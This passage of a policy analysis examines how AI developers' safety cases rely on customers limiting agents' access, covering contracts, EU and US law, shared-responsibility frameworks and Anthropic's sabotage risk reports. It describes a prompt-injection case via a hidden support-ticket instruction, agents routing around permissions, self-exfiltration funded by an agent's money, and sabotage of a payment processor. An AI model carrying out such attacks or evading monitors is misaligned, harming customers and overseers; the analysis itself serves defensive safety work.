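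Rewards may work better than threats at getting customers to keep safeguards on. OpenAI promises to cover API customers against claims that the model's output infringes someone's intellectual property, unless the customer disabled or ignored relevant safety features or restrictions. A developer could likewise cover losses from an agent's mistaken purchases, on condition that the customer kept the spending limit on. The customer would then want to keep the limit and be able to prove it, and that proof would be evidence for the safety case. The cover probably wouldn't cost the developer much if the limit is $500.

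### Sanctions after the event

How much a right to cut off achieves depends on how long a dangerous deployment stays open. The average number open at any moment is the number of new ones per day times the average number of days each lasts. In the invented example, 1,160 contracted deployments had unrestricted payment rights. Suppose customers create 20 of these a day, the developer takes 28 days to notice each one, and the customer then has 30 days to put it right:

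20 × (28 + 30) = 1,160

Thirty days is also how long Anthropic's terms give either side to cure a material breach before the other can terminate the contract. If the developer instead uses a right to suspend immediately, each dangerous deployment lasts 28 days, and the number open at once falls to 560, with $28 million between them. If it also notices each one within five days, the number falls to 100 and the money to $5 million. Faster detection and a right to suspend immediately are therefore worth paying for.

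But these figures describe what agents could spend at one moment. Over six months, customers would open about 3,640 such deployments, in which agents could spend a total of about $182 million. If the agents spent the money as soon as they could, suspending each deployment after five days would be too late in every case.

An attack on payments from inside the processor leaves even less time to respond. An agent with an administrator's credential might do the damage in minutes, and suspending the processor's account the next morning wouldn't undo it. The agent also isn't a party to the contract, so if it is pursuing its own aims, the threat of suspending its deployer's account may not deter it.

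Suing the customer would add little. Anthropic's terms limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and exclude indirect losses. The limit doesn't apply to the customer's duty to cover third-party claims if its use of the service broke the usage policy. The retailer could therefore owe far more than its fees, but a furniture retailer can't pay for a national payments outage. Once a possible loss exceeds everything a company owns, making it larger gives the company no more reason to be careful.

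### Screening customers beforehand

The strongest reply to this is that developers can decide in advance who gets the most dangerous capabilities, rather than waiting for a breach. Anthropic's safeguards block some requests in fields such as cybersecurity by default, and customers with a legitimate need can apply to its Cyber Verification Program or Life Sciences Verification Program for adjusted safeguards. Those who don't qualify remain blocked, whether or not anyone detects misuse.

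These programmes control what the model will help with. To support an access claim, a developer would also have to screen customers based on what their agents can reach. It might offer payment tools only to customers whose identity it has checked, and higher spending limits only to those who have shown how they enforce such limits.

Screening works reasonably well against malicious customers. Suppose 10,000 customers apply for payment tools, ten of them are criminals, and the screening rejects 90 per cent of the criminals and 2 per cent of the honest applicants. One criminal gets in, and about 200 honest customers have to appeal. That criminal's $50,000 is negligible compared with the $20 million that the outside attack needs. All ten criminals together wouldn't have had enough money either, but without screening many more might have applied.

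Screening customers by reputation works much less well when the danger comes from the model. A payment processor would pass almost any screening, because it is a registered company with real staff and good reasons to want an agent that can administer its systems. But its deployment is also the one that opens the inside route. Such screening tends to approve the organisations whose access credentials could do the most damage, so the developer has to check the set-up as well as the customer. Before serving the processor, the developer could ask for evidence that the processor's own systems require a person to approve administrative commands.

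The developer's enforcement of a tier is also limited to what customers send it. It can refuse an unqualified customer's requests if they include a payment tool, but it can't stop that customer from leaving a cloud key on a computer where a coding agent runs, as the retailer's administrator might.

Screening also fails if someone other than the screened person uses the account. Anthropic forbids customers from reselling access without permission or evading a ban through another account, and OpenAI's business terms prohibited the sale of API keys. Honest customers will obey such rules, but attackers have already used stolen accounts and keys, so the developer has to combine screening with monitoring that can detect when an account changes hands.

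A safety case should also cover exceptions to usage policies. Anthropic, for example, may agree to different use restrictions with certain government customers if it judges the restrictions and safeguards adequate. Such exceptions may be sensible, but a government can give an agent access to far more consequential systems than a retailer can. A developer with 20 such contracts should assess each one separately instead of treating them as part of an average.

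### Duties under the EU AI Act

A legal duty has an advantage over a contract because a customer can't escape it by switching to another developer. The European Union's AI Act divides its duties among the provider of a general-purpose model, the provider of an AI system and the deployer who uses the system. One company can hold several of these roles. For example, OpenAI provides both the model and the system when it sells Codex. If the retailer builds its own agent on OpenAI's API, it may become the provider of that system as well as its deployer.

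Gardhouse and colleagues see a mismatch between these roles and what each company knows. The model's provider has more technical expertise, while the system's provider and the deployer know more about the setting. The model's provider can't foresee every risk that arises once someone connects the model to particular tools, so risk management has to continue after deployment.

The most promising provision for turning an access assumption into an enforceable duty is Article 26, which obliges deployers of high-risk systems to take appropriate measures to follow the instructions for use. Deployers must also assign human oversight to competent people, monitor how the system operates, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If the instructions said that an agent must not hold a credential allowing more than $500 of unapproved payments, a deployer that gave the agent one could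 be breaking the law as well as its contract.

Most agents will probably not count as high-risk under the Act. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its intended use falls in one of eight listed areas, which include education and the administration of justice. An agent that edits code or buys printer paper normally fits neither description. The Act would then not require its deployer to follow the instructions, even if the agent had access to a great deal of money.

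The European Commission published draft guidelines in May 2026 on when a general-purpose system counts as high-risk. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, such a system will be high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials, including the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if those materials show that such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A reviewer could apply the same rule to a safety case. If a developer assumes that nobody will give its agent an administrator's credential at a payment processor, but its sales material shows the agent administering payment systems, the reviewer should disregard the assumption.

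The classification gives developers an incentive to consistently exclude high-risk uses, because doing so avoids the heavy duties of a high-risk provider. But the legal duty on deployers to follow the developer's instructions then doesn't apply. If a customer changes the system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk, the customer becomes the provider. The developer must then supply technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing, unless it had "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt the system in this way. The developer may therefore have less contact with a customer when that customer starts using the agent for something more dangerous.

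This year's amendments postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products, so a safety case can't rely on them for a claim about the six months after a release in October 2026. Even after those dates, someone has to detect any breach. The permissions would be hidden from a national authority, as they are from the developer, but the authority can demand documents that a customer might refuse to show a supplier.

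### What frontier rules make developers assess

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is for the companies that train them. It is voluntary, but a developer that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding duties in the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models with systemic risk, meaning risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely. Developers must always assess four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

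The code comes closer than the Act to requiring an access claim. Developers must consider how a model's capabilities are likely to appear in deployment and test the model with the tools and surrounding software that turn it into an agent. The code lists the model's access to tools and physical systems and the level of human oversight as sources of risk. Developers must also monitor the model after release and include a safety margin for uncertainty. If they find the risk unacceptable, they must restrict the deployment or hold it back.

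A developer could hardly meet these requirements for the payments attack without some estimate of how much money its agents can access. But the duty to make that estimate is the developer's, and a customer who grants unrestricted payment rights hasn't broken the code. The code gives the developer a reason to record its access assumptions and revise them when monitoring shows they are wrong, but it doesn't ensure that they are true.

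California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as enacted in 2025, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on the model's use. The law specifically requires the framework to cover risks from the developer's internal use of its models, but has no comparable requirement for credentials that customers supply.

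The law can still penalize a developer for publishing a false access assumption. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its management, except those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. Suppose a developer publishes the $500 condition and says its customers comply with it, although its own audits have found 1,160 that don't. The state's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. That gives the developer a reason to check the claim before making it, but the law doesn't require the 1,160 customers to change anything.

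New York's RAISE Act also relies on developers to publish and follow safety plans and to report incidents. If a developer cites it or Illinois's frontier law to support an access assumption, a reviewer should ask which provision binds customers or requires the developer to check the permissions customers grant. If there is no such provision, the reviewer should not change the assumption's label.

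## Dividing responsibility between developer and customer

Cloud companies have long published shared-responsibility models, which list what the provider and the customer each have to secure. Several organisations have now written versions for AI agents. The history of cloud computing shows why a developer's safety case needs more evidence than one of these models to support a claim that customers limit what agents can reach.

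### The cloud model

The best-known example is the *Shared Responsibility Model* of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. AWS secures the buildings, hardware, networks and software that run its services, which it calls security "of" the cloud. Customers handle security "in" the cloud, which includes their data, settings and the permissions they grant.

The division of responsibility depends on the type of service. A customer that rents a virtual server from Amazon EC2 has to update the operating system, maintain the programs it installs and configure the firewall. With the storage service Amazon S3, AWS runs the operating system and the platform, but the customer must still manage its data, choose how to encrypt it and set permissions with AWS's identity tools. With both services, the customer decides who can access the data.

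AWS also divides up individual security measures. Customers fully inherit some of them, such as the physical protection of a data centre. Others are shared. For example, AWS patches its infrastructure and trains its staff, while customers patch their own software and train their own staff. AWS gives customers compliance documents to help them check the measures they rely on. A safety case for agents needs customers to give evidence to the provider, which AWS's model doesn't require.

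### Duties that customers missed

Early customers often thought AWS would protect their data because it was in the cloud, according to SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026). In June 2017, a misconfigured S3 store at Deep Root Analytics, a political data company, exposed 198 million American voter records. Backslash Security points out that AWS's infrastructure was working and the access controls existed, but the customer hadn't turned them on.

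A similar failure led to data thefts from customers of Snowflake, a cloud data company, in 2024. Thieves used stolen passwords to sign in to accounts that lacked multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity. Snowflake offered multi-factor login but let customers decide whether to use it. Mandiant, the security firm that investigated, found no evidence that the passwords came from a breach of Snowflake's systems. Snowflake and Mandiant told roughly 165 organisations that thieves might have reached their data.

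Both providers later tightened their default settings. Since April 2023, AWS has blocked public access to new S3 buckets unless the customer lifts the block. In late 2024, Snowflake began requiring multi-factor login by default for people using passwords in new accounts. Both companies had evidently concluded that telling customers about their duties wasn't enough.

It's harder to say how much the new defaults helped. A fair test would compare similar customers before and after the change and separate new stores from old ones that kept their settings, but good counts of this kind are hard to find. A developer therefore can't use the cloud's record to estimate what share of its customers will neglect a duty, or how much a safer default would reduce that share.

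AWS's division of duties clearly made permissions the customer's job, both before and after the Deep Root leak. The leak didn't reveal a mistake in that division; the customer didn't do its part. Publishing a division of duties is not evidence that anyone meets them, so a safety case should label such a duty "merely expected" unless the deployer has accepted it.

### Six approaches to agents

The most detailed framework for agents is the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project. It divides an AI system into five layers, from the business that uses it down to the company that supplies the model, and calls for exactly one accountable party for each component. SiliconANGLE separates three terms that people often confuse. Whoever performs a task is responsible for it, whoever must answer for the result is accountable, and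 whoever bears the cost is liable. CoSAI describes its framework as mainly about accountability, but an access claim depends mostly on responsibility, meaning whether someone performs the task.

CoSAI makes the organisation that uses an agent accountable for managing identity and access, and the cloud or platform provider responsible for it. It makes the application developer, which builds the model into a product, accountable for plugins and data connections, and the organisation that uses the product responsible for them. Which company holds each role can depend on what the customer buys. If the furniture retailer uses a finished coding agent, the AI company is both model provider and application developer. If the retailer builds its own agent on the company's API, the retailer becomes the application developer.

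Accountability for an agent's behaviour depends on how independently it works, which CoSAI grades from 0 to 5. At levels 0 and 1, where a person starts every action, the user or the user's organisation is accountable. At levels 2 and 3, where the agent carries out approved plans or works within guardrails, accountability shifts to the application developer. At levels 4 and 5, the application developer shares accountability with the provider of the agent platform. TecnoAndroid notes that this is hard to reconcile with the rule of one accountable party. A user could also move an agent to another level by changing its permission mode, which might make a different company accountable.

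Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a post from April 2026, describes four components of an agent: the model, the harness, the tools and the environment it runs in. It urges customers to think carefully about the tools, data and permissions they give an agent. Backslash Security claims that Anthropic has divided responsibility for agents the same way cloud companies divided it for the cloud, but the post doesn't assign responsibility for each component.

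In a submission to NIST, the American standards agency, Anthropic (2026) expects model developers to make their models more robust against attack, and deployers to isolate agents, apply least privilege, watch for unusual behaviour and keep logs. It does not say what should happen when one agent hands a task to another. The second agent might inherit the first one's permissions or credentials, and Anthropic calls handling such permissions a significant unsolved challenge.

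*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, divides the work similarly. Developers should anticipate how customers are likely to deploy their models, and deployers should restrict what agents can access. Users also have a role because the possible damage grows with the permissions they grant. The brief also defines a role for companies that supply tools and harnesses but gives them no duties.

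The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) starts from an earlier framework that divides 247 control objectives among five roles, from the cloud provider to the customer. It adds an "Agent Owner", who is ultimately accountable for everything the agent does and can't delegate that accountability. It also defines chains of accountability for agents that pass work to other agents.

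TecnoAndroid summarises the positions of Microsoft and AWS. Microsoft's responsibility matrix covers three types of cloud service and leaves the customer responsible for an agent's actions in all three. AWS has no matrix for agents, but its guidance gives whoever assembles the system final responsibility for the agent's behaviour and permissions, and recommends limits outside the agent. Mondaq's *Every AI Agent In Your Enterprise Needs A Human* reports that Microsoft's annual threat report also says every agent needs its own identity and a human sponsor.

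| | Permissions | Identity | The agent's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | The customer | The customer, with a human sponsor for each agent | The customer |
| AWS | Whoever assembles the system | No rule specific to agents | Whoever assembles the system |
| Anthropic | The customer chooses them | No owner named; delegation between agents is unsolved | No general rule |
| CoSAI | The application developer builds the limits; the customer decides what the agent may reach | The customer is accountable; the platform provider is responsible | Depends on how independently the agent works |
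| Frontier Model Forum | Deployers restrict them; users grant them | An open research question | Shared, with no fixed division |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Controls divided among five roles | Controls divided among five roles | The Agent Owner |

The frameworks differ most on who is responsible for the agent's behaviour. Most give the customer much of the decision about permissions, as AWS did with cloud storage. A developer that cites any of them to support a claim about access is therefore mostly citing someone else's duties.

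Some of those duties may not be assigned to anyone. ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability* cites a 2025 Wharton business school report that a third of enterprises have no individual role accountable for AI. In a survey of 2,025 office workers by the software company Asana, a third didn't know whom to contact about a problem with AI. At the retailer, the head of engineering, the systems administrator and the office worker each granted one credential, possibly without knowing about the other two. The retailer could name any of them as Agent Owner, but that person would also need a list of all three credentials and the authority to revoke them.

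### A hostile support ticket

TecnoAndroid's example of an agent that follows instructions hidden in a support ticket is a good test of these frameworks. Suppose a stranger sends the retailer a ticket about a broken login page, with hidden text telling the agent to add code that copies customers' passwords. The agent writes the code and uploads it with the head of engineering's token, which covers every repository. Five controls could stop this attack.

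| Control | Who can apply it | What the developer could show a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Scan the ticket for hidden instructions | The developer | How many attacks the scan misses in tests |
| Check the agent's action before it runs | The developer, if the customer leaves the check on | Test results, and the share of sessions that use the check |
| Limit the token to one repository | The retailer | Nothing, unless it audits the token |
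| Protect the main version of the code against direct changes | The retailer, in its GitHub settings | Nothing, unless the retailer shares those settings |
| Have a person review the change before it goes live | The retailer | Nothing, unless the retailer shares its review records |

TecnoAndroid reports that the suppliers in this chain leave much of the responsibility to others. The MCP specification makes the software that connects to a server responsible for checking inputs. It recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but says the protocol can't enforce this. Atlassian, which makes software for handling tickets, treats connecting an agent to its products as the customer's choice. GitHub accepts any upload with a valid token unless the customer has protected the main version of the code, and by default that protection doesn't apply to administrators. The head of engineering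 is probably an administrator, so her token could bypass the protection even if the retailer had turned it on.

CoSAI considers a similar attack, in which hidden instructions make a chatbot reveal personal data. It holds the model provider accountable for the model's vulnerability to such instructions and for documenting it, the platform provider for isolating customers from one another, and the application developer for guardrails and access controls. The deploying organisation is accountable for deciding which data the chatbot could reach. In the ticket example, the same division would make the retailer accountable for the token's excessive access, and the AI company for the model's mistake and the missing guardrails.

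The other frameworks divide responsibility differently. Microsoft's matrix would leave the retailer responsible for the upload. According to TecnoAndroid's account of AWS's guidance, responsibility would fall to whoever assembled the system, which is the AI company if the retailer bought a finished agent. The Cloud Security Alliance would hold the Agent Owner accountable for the whole episode. Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum describe what each party should have done beforehand, but not who is accountable for the result.

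The borrowed token makes it harder still to say who is accountable. In *Zero risk isn't the job* (2026), Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, describes two simple cases. In one, an agent with its own narrow account does one job for the business. In the other, an employee works with an agent on a laptop and is accountable for what it does. Accountability becomes ambiguous when an agent uses a person's identity in systems that the person isn't watching, as the retailer's agent does. Giving the agent a separate identity may not solve this. TecnoAndroid notes that a Microsoft access policy aimed at an agent doesn't cover requests the agent makes on a user's behalf.

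Records may not settle who was responsible afterwards either, because no company's log captures what agents pass to one another, according to Observer's *A.I. Needs an Audit Trail. It Also Needs Someone to Own It* (2026). Even a full record wouldn't be enough to repair the damage. SiliconANGLE points out that restoring a system from a backup doesn't show which of an agent's changes were legitimate, and that undoing all of them may destroy good work.

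The Frontier Model Forum reports a simple rule for preventing data theft, which is that an agent should not combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The retailer could apply the same idea by letting the agent that reads tickets draft changes but not upload them. This would be somewhat less convenient, and the developer still couldn't tell from the rule's existence how many customers follow it.

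### Why several duties can fail together

The retailer is responsible for three of the five controls in the table. One busy head of engineering may neglect all three, so a safety case could be wrong to treat them as independent layers of protection.

Suppose that nine customers in ten are careful and neglect each of the three controls 2 per cent of the time. The tenth is careless and neglects each one 80 per cent of the time. Across all customers, the average rate of neglect is 9.8 per cent:

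0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.098

If each control failed independently at that rate, the share of deployments without any of the three would be 0.098³, or about one in 1,060. But the failures cluster at careless customers, and the true share is much higher:

0.9 × 0.02³ + 0.1 × 0.80³ ≈ 0.051

If the developer's 580,000 contracted deployments all ran coding agents like this one, about 29,700 would have none of the three controls. The estimate would be about 550 if we assumed that customers neglect each control independently. Giving the careless customers a fourth duty would help little, since they would probably neglect it too.

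A control that the developer runs and customers can't turn off doesn't depend on customers' habits. If each of the 29,700 deployments received one hostile ticket, a check that stopped nine attacks in ten would let about 2,970 through. That is still far too many, but no extra instruction to customers is likely to stop as many attacks.

### The case for making deployers responsible

Deployers know things that developers can't see. TecnoAndroid gives the example of an agent deleting files from Google Drive, which could be sabotage or routine tidying. Anthropic told NIST that whether an action is consequential often depends on context the model can't see, which limits how well even a good model can protect its user. According to SiliconANGLE, the security company CrowdStrike similarly holds that only its customers know how critical each of their systems is.

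Customers also control many of the strongest restrictions. According to Anthropic's submission, the harness and the environment determine how much damage an agent can do when something goes wrong. Customers often set up the environment, and sometimes the harness.

Another argument for holding customers responsible is fairness. SC Media's opinion piece *Humans are the real AI risk* argues that an organisation makes a business decision when it gives an agent unrestricted write access to production databases without approvals or monitoring. Since the organisation benefits from that access, its executives should be accountable for the consequences. The piece adds that once a developer publishes a model's weights, it no longer controls the model, and more of the accountability shifts to whoever runs it.

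### The case for making developers responsible

Deployers may know their own business but not the model. After the model behind Anthropic's agent for investigating failures changed, the agent asked another agent to make a repair, although its permissions hadn't changed. Clinton concludes from this that companies should base limits on an agent's access and actions, not on what they think today's model can do. That is good advice, but Anthropic's security team could read the agent's reasoning and review its logs, whereas a furniture retailer may not even notice that the model has changed.

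Developers can also see patterns across customers, as Anthropic did when it caught attackers using stolen accounts. They can protect all their customers with one change, whereas customers have to act one at a time. Customers also monitor each agent less closely as they add more. Observer suggests that a person can read the output of five agents but only samples the output of 30, and that nobody reads everything 300 agents produce.

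A judge reasoned similarly in an American lawsuit against the chatbot company Character Technologies and Google. According to Observer, she allowed most of the claims to proceed because the companies had created the risk by releasing the app, could foresee the harm and had the power to act. The case settled before an appeal, so it set no precedent. Her reasoning still applies outside court to a developer that can change its product after selling it.

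PointGuard AI's *Debating AI Security Shared Responsibility While the House is On Fire* calls it "responsibility deflection" when companies expect customers to make up for unsafe defaults through human oversight. PointGuard AI sells AI security, so it has a commercial interest in the question. But AWS's and Snowflake's later changes support the criticism, because both companies could have shipped the safer default earlier.

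### Dividing the duty by control

A familiar principle in the economics of accidents is to give a duty to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Suppose a payment limit takes each customer 20 minutes to set up, or about 193,000 hours across 580,000 deployments. If the developer could build the same limit into its product in 5,000 hours, it should do so. But the retailer should choose which repository its agent needs, because only the retailer can sensibly make that decision and it takes a few minutes.

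Under this principle, each party is responsible for what it controls. Developers should handle whatever works the same way for all customers, such as safe defaults, tests of the model and checks for hidden instructions. Deployers should make the choices that depend on their business. SC Media's proposal fits this division well, since it would hold vendors responsible for foreseeable failures they chose not to address and deployers responsible for the access they grant.

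The Frontier Model Forum recommends that guidance match the layers each party directly controls. But developers partly choose what they control, so a developer that lets customers run the harness and keep the credentials has fewer duties under this rule than one that runs everything itself. A reviewer should therefore ask whether the developer could have kept a control that it handed to customers, and what the drawbacks of keeping it would have been.

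Other companies could take on some of the duty. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* describes a workshop whose participants discussed whether a focus on developers and deployers is too narrow. They expected that online shops and similar platforms would restrict agents and demand stricter proof of identity if the platforms were liable for agents' actions. A card issuer that refuses large payments by agents protects against many developers' models at once. A developer could cite such a limit in its safety case if the issuer confirmed it and agreed to give notice before changing it.

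Lawmakers haven't settled the dispute. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) says a bill announced in the US Senate on 1 October could make both builders and operators liable for hacking by their agents, while one large provider's terms make the customer "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

### Where the comparison with the cloud weakens

Unlike an S3 store, an agent may find a way around its settings that neither the provider nor the customer thought of. Anthropic gave NIST the example of an agent without access to email that passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. Another agent can't open the personnel system but works out employees' salaries from budgets, job offers and public information. Both agents stay within their permissions and pursue the user's goal.

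In cases like these, the customer may have set every permission according to the framework and the provider may have secured every component. A framework based on whose control failed would then identify no failure. Existing definitions of a security incident have the same gap. NIST's definition covers events "without lawful authority", but the user in the first example had granted access to the calendar. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that Microsoft raised the same problem in its own submission.

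A safety case may use incident reports to check whether customers meet their duties. If customers report only break-ins and stolen passwords, the developer won't hear about agents that caused harm with permissions they legitimately held. The developer would need to ask about those cases separately, in terms that customers recognise. For example, it could ask whether an agent has ever achieved something that its users thought its permissions ruled out.

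Agents also leave people less time to correct problems. Clinton cites a 2026 report by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, in which organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an incident caused by an insider. An agent can take thousands of actions in a day. A customer's duty to monitor its agents therefore gives much less protection than the same duty in cloud storage, unless the customer can also stop the agents quickly. Claude Cowork gives administrators a single switch that disconnects outside services for every user, including in sessions already running. If a customer has such a switch, a reviewer should ask who can use it at night.

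The other weakness is that even the cloud model never protected everyone affected. The voters whose records Deep Root exposed had no contract with it or with AWS. A catastrophe would harm far more people who have no say in how the developer and the customer divide the work. The customer would also bear only a tiny part of the loss, which gives it less reason to take care.

Suppose the retailer can spend $500 a year on a precaution that lowers its yearly chance of a $200,000 data breach by one percentage point. The precaution saves it $2,000 a year on average, so it has good reason to pay. With a different precaution, also costing $500 a year, the yearly chance that its agents help cause a $5 billion payments outage falls by one in a million. This saves the country $5,000 a year on average, but it saves the retailer only $2 a year if the retailer can lose at most the $2 million it owns.

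The customer's interests sometimes coincide with those of outsiders. A retailer that guards its own $50,000 against a misbehaving agent also prevents that money from being used in the outside attack on card payments. A payment processor has even more reason to protect its systems from the inside attack, because an outage lasting days could ruin it. A developer can reasonably expect customers to take precautions that pay for themselves. Where most of the benefit goes to outsiders, the developer should enforce the limit itself or pay for the precaution, and should check that either is in place before counting on it.

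## How published risk reports treat access outside the developer

Most published divisions of responsibility leave permissions to the customer. A developer assessing the risk of catastrophe from its own models must therefore decide how to treat those permissions, even if it decides to leave them out. Five reports that Anthropic published between October 2025 and August 2026 show how one developer has done this. The reports deal largely with misaligned actions, meaning harmful actions that nobody wanted the model to take, and Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophe from these as "low" or "very low".

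A reader can work out how far such a rating depends on customers in four steps.

1. Find every sentence about use outside the developer. A search for "external", "third parties", "governments" and "affordances" turns up most of them.
2. Label the assumption in each sentence as enforced by the developer, required of the deployer or merely expected.
3. Strike the sentence out and see whether the rest of the argument still supports the rating.
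4. Put the sentence back, strike out the evidence about the model's aims and abilities instead, and see whether limited access could support the rating alone.

If the rating does not fall in step 3, the access assumption only adds a margin of safety, and a reviewer can accept weak evidence for it. If the rating does fall, the developer needs the kind of evidence that goes with the label.

### Wide claims and narrow evidence

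In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assess the risk of sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4, an exercise they present as practice for duties the company might face later. Sabotage here means misaligned actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report excludes harm that people deliberately cause with the model, so its conclusion does not cover malicious customers. It does cover both external and internal use, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR, a research organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, carried out this outside review at Anthropic's request.

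The analysis is narrower than the conclusion because Anthropic concentrated on pathways to catastrophe that run through Anthropic itself or a major government, where it expected Opus 4 to have "the most powerful affordances readily at hand." Anthropic can check what its own agents can access, but its view of access at other organizations is only an expectation. That expectation is also only relative: it implies that a payment processor gives its agents less power than Anthropic or a government does, but the processor could still give them enough to stop a country's card payments.

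Removing the ranking weakens the argument less than one might expect. Anthropic bases its conclusion on four things: the limits of Opus 4's abilities, its lack of consistent dangerous goals, its similarity to earlier models, and monitoring and security measures that limit its affordances. The monitoring and security exist mainly inside Anthropic, but the model has the same limitations wherever it is used. Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that took more than tens of minutes, and on complex tasks it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning even when testers told it to. It also repeatedly tried to receive payments at account numbers it had made up. A model like that would probably have bungled the payments attack even with $20 million to spend.

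For ordinary customers, then, the pilot was mostly an inability argument, which would hold only while models stayed that unreliable. Anthropic expected to need much stronger assessments and safeguards for near-future models.

### What the Opus 4.6 report assumes about outsiders

Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 is more open about what the company doesn't know. Anthropic writes that "we know less" about precisely how others use the model than about how Anthropic uses it. The company expected substantial use by the public, major governments and large technology companies, including some that build competing models.

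Anthropic's monitoring was almost entirely internal. For more than 90 per cent of its employees, a second model checked at least a tenth of Claude Code's edits and commands, which produced about 10,000 alerts a week for further filtering. Anthropic had no automatic monitor for sabotage in external deployments and relied instead on voluntary reports, made for instance by email, on social media or with the thumbs-down button.

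The table below shows the strike-out test applied to the main assumptions about outsiders. Anthropic assigned the strength ratings, and the labels mean the same as they did earlier for access assumptions.

| Assumption | Label | If a reader strikes it out |
|---|---|---|
| Other AI companies won't use Claude at large scale to develop competing models, because the terms of service forbid it | Required of the deployer, though privacy limits enforcement | Little changes, since Anthropic rates this factor as weak |
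| Operators at other AI companies would have a fairly good chance of noticing steps towards a catastrophe | Merely expected | The case against sabotage there loses one of its two moderate factors |
| Governments make more limited use of Claude than Anthropic does | Merely expected | A moderate factor goes, but a strong one remains: the model's apparent lack of dangerous goals |
| Operators in governments would notice steps towards a catastrophe | Merely expected | Little changes, since Anthropic rates this factor as weak |
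| No major government relies on Claude so heavily that it could sway high-stakes decisions | Merely expected | By Anthropic's own criteria, the whole argument comes into doubt |

The assumption about operators at other AI companies matters most for the strike-out test, but it has little support. Anthropic gives almost the same reason for this assumption as for the one about operators in governments, yet rates the company assumption as moderate and the government one as weak without explaining the difference. The difference may be justified, because an engineer who sees an agent delete a safety check has something definite to object to, while a minister's adviser who reads a slanted summary may notice nothing wrong.

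Anthropic's evidence about its own staff also counts against both assumptions. Most staff who use Claude Code let it make changes and run simple commands without asking. When it does ask, human review appears weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task. If staff at a company that studies sabotage approve commands this readily, operators at other companies are unlikely to be much stricter.

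Anthropic's study of API tool calls found that most appeared to involve a human. This is initial evidence that operators are present, but it doesn't show that they would notice sabotage.

Anthropic's assumption about governments is the closest it comes to a real claim about access. It argues that governments adopt new technology cautiously and that AI models don't have a reputation for high reliability. Both reasons were plausible in February 2026, but neither prevents a government from giving a model more access. An official who wants a faster briefing can remove the restriction without telling Anthropic, and as the models become more reliable, more officials will want to. Anthropic places most of the risk outside AI developers in governments, so a large share of that risk depends on officials continuing to be cautious.

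Anthropic attaches a condition to the assumption. If it gets credible evidence that a major government which uses Claude relies heavily on any such system for high-stakes decisions, it will treat the argument as open to doubt. The condition is sensible, but it works only if the evidence reaches Anthropic, and the company admits elsewhere in the same analysis that its limited view of government use makes realistic testing harder. Another condition applies when a new model works in a setting where sabotage is a clear risk and fewer than 25 technical staff have any meaningful view of its behaviour. Anthropic doesn't specify whose staff it means. If it means the customer's, a small office running one powerful agent could have fewer than 25 from the start.

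### Where the pathways stop

Anthropic sorts the risk into eight pathways. Six run through its own operations, one through other AI developers and one through major governments. None runs through a bank, a hospital, a power company or a payment processor. Anthropic claims that these pathways, together with others that have similar risk factors and safeguards, cover the vast majority of the relevant risk, but it doesn't claim that the list is complete.

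The inside route to the payments attack, in which an agent with an administrator's credential sabotages a processor, is a test of that claim. The lack of dangerous goals would apply to this route as much as to any other pathway. Restricted affordances would not apply, because the processor granted the credential on purpose, and neither would Anthropic's monitoring. The inside route therefore resembles the government pathway without its moderate factor, and Anthropic does not argue separately that what remains is enough.

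Money is also almost absent from the reports. It comes up in the pathway where a model copies itself to an outside server and has to pay to keep running. Anthropic argues that such a copy might shut down for lack of funds, but gives this factor little weight. That is right, because the copy may not need to earn money. A customer's agent with $50,000 and no spending limit could pay for the server.

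In Anthropic's summary of the pathways, the model's lack of harmful tendencies is a strong factor for three of the eight pathways and a moderate one for the other five. Limited affordances are listed only for the pathway involving governments, as a moderate factor. Anthropic adds that the model's limited abilities are central to many of the arguments even where the summary doesn't list them. Without the evidence about the model's aims and abilities, the evidence about access could not support a rating of "very low" for any pathway outside Anthropic. The conclusion about customers is mainly a claim that the model wouldn't attempt sabotage and would do it badly if it tried.

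This argument is reasonable, and it holds even if customers grant another permission. But a developer that cites the Opus 4.6 report as a precedent for relying on limited access has misread it.

### Two meanings of access control

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) widened the scope from one model to everything Anthropic does. It rates four kinds of catastrophic risk: sabotage and the production of known chemical or biological weapons (both "very low but not negligible"), automated research ("very low"), and the production of novel weapons ("low", with substantial uncertainty).

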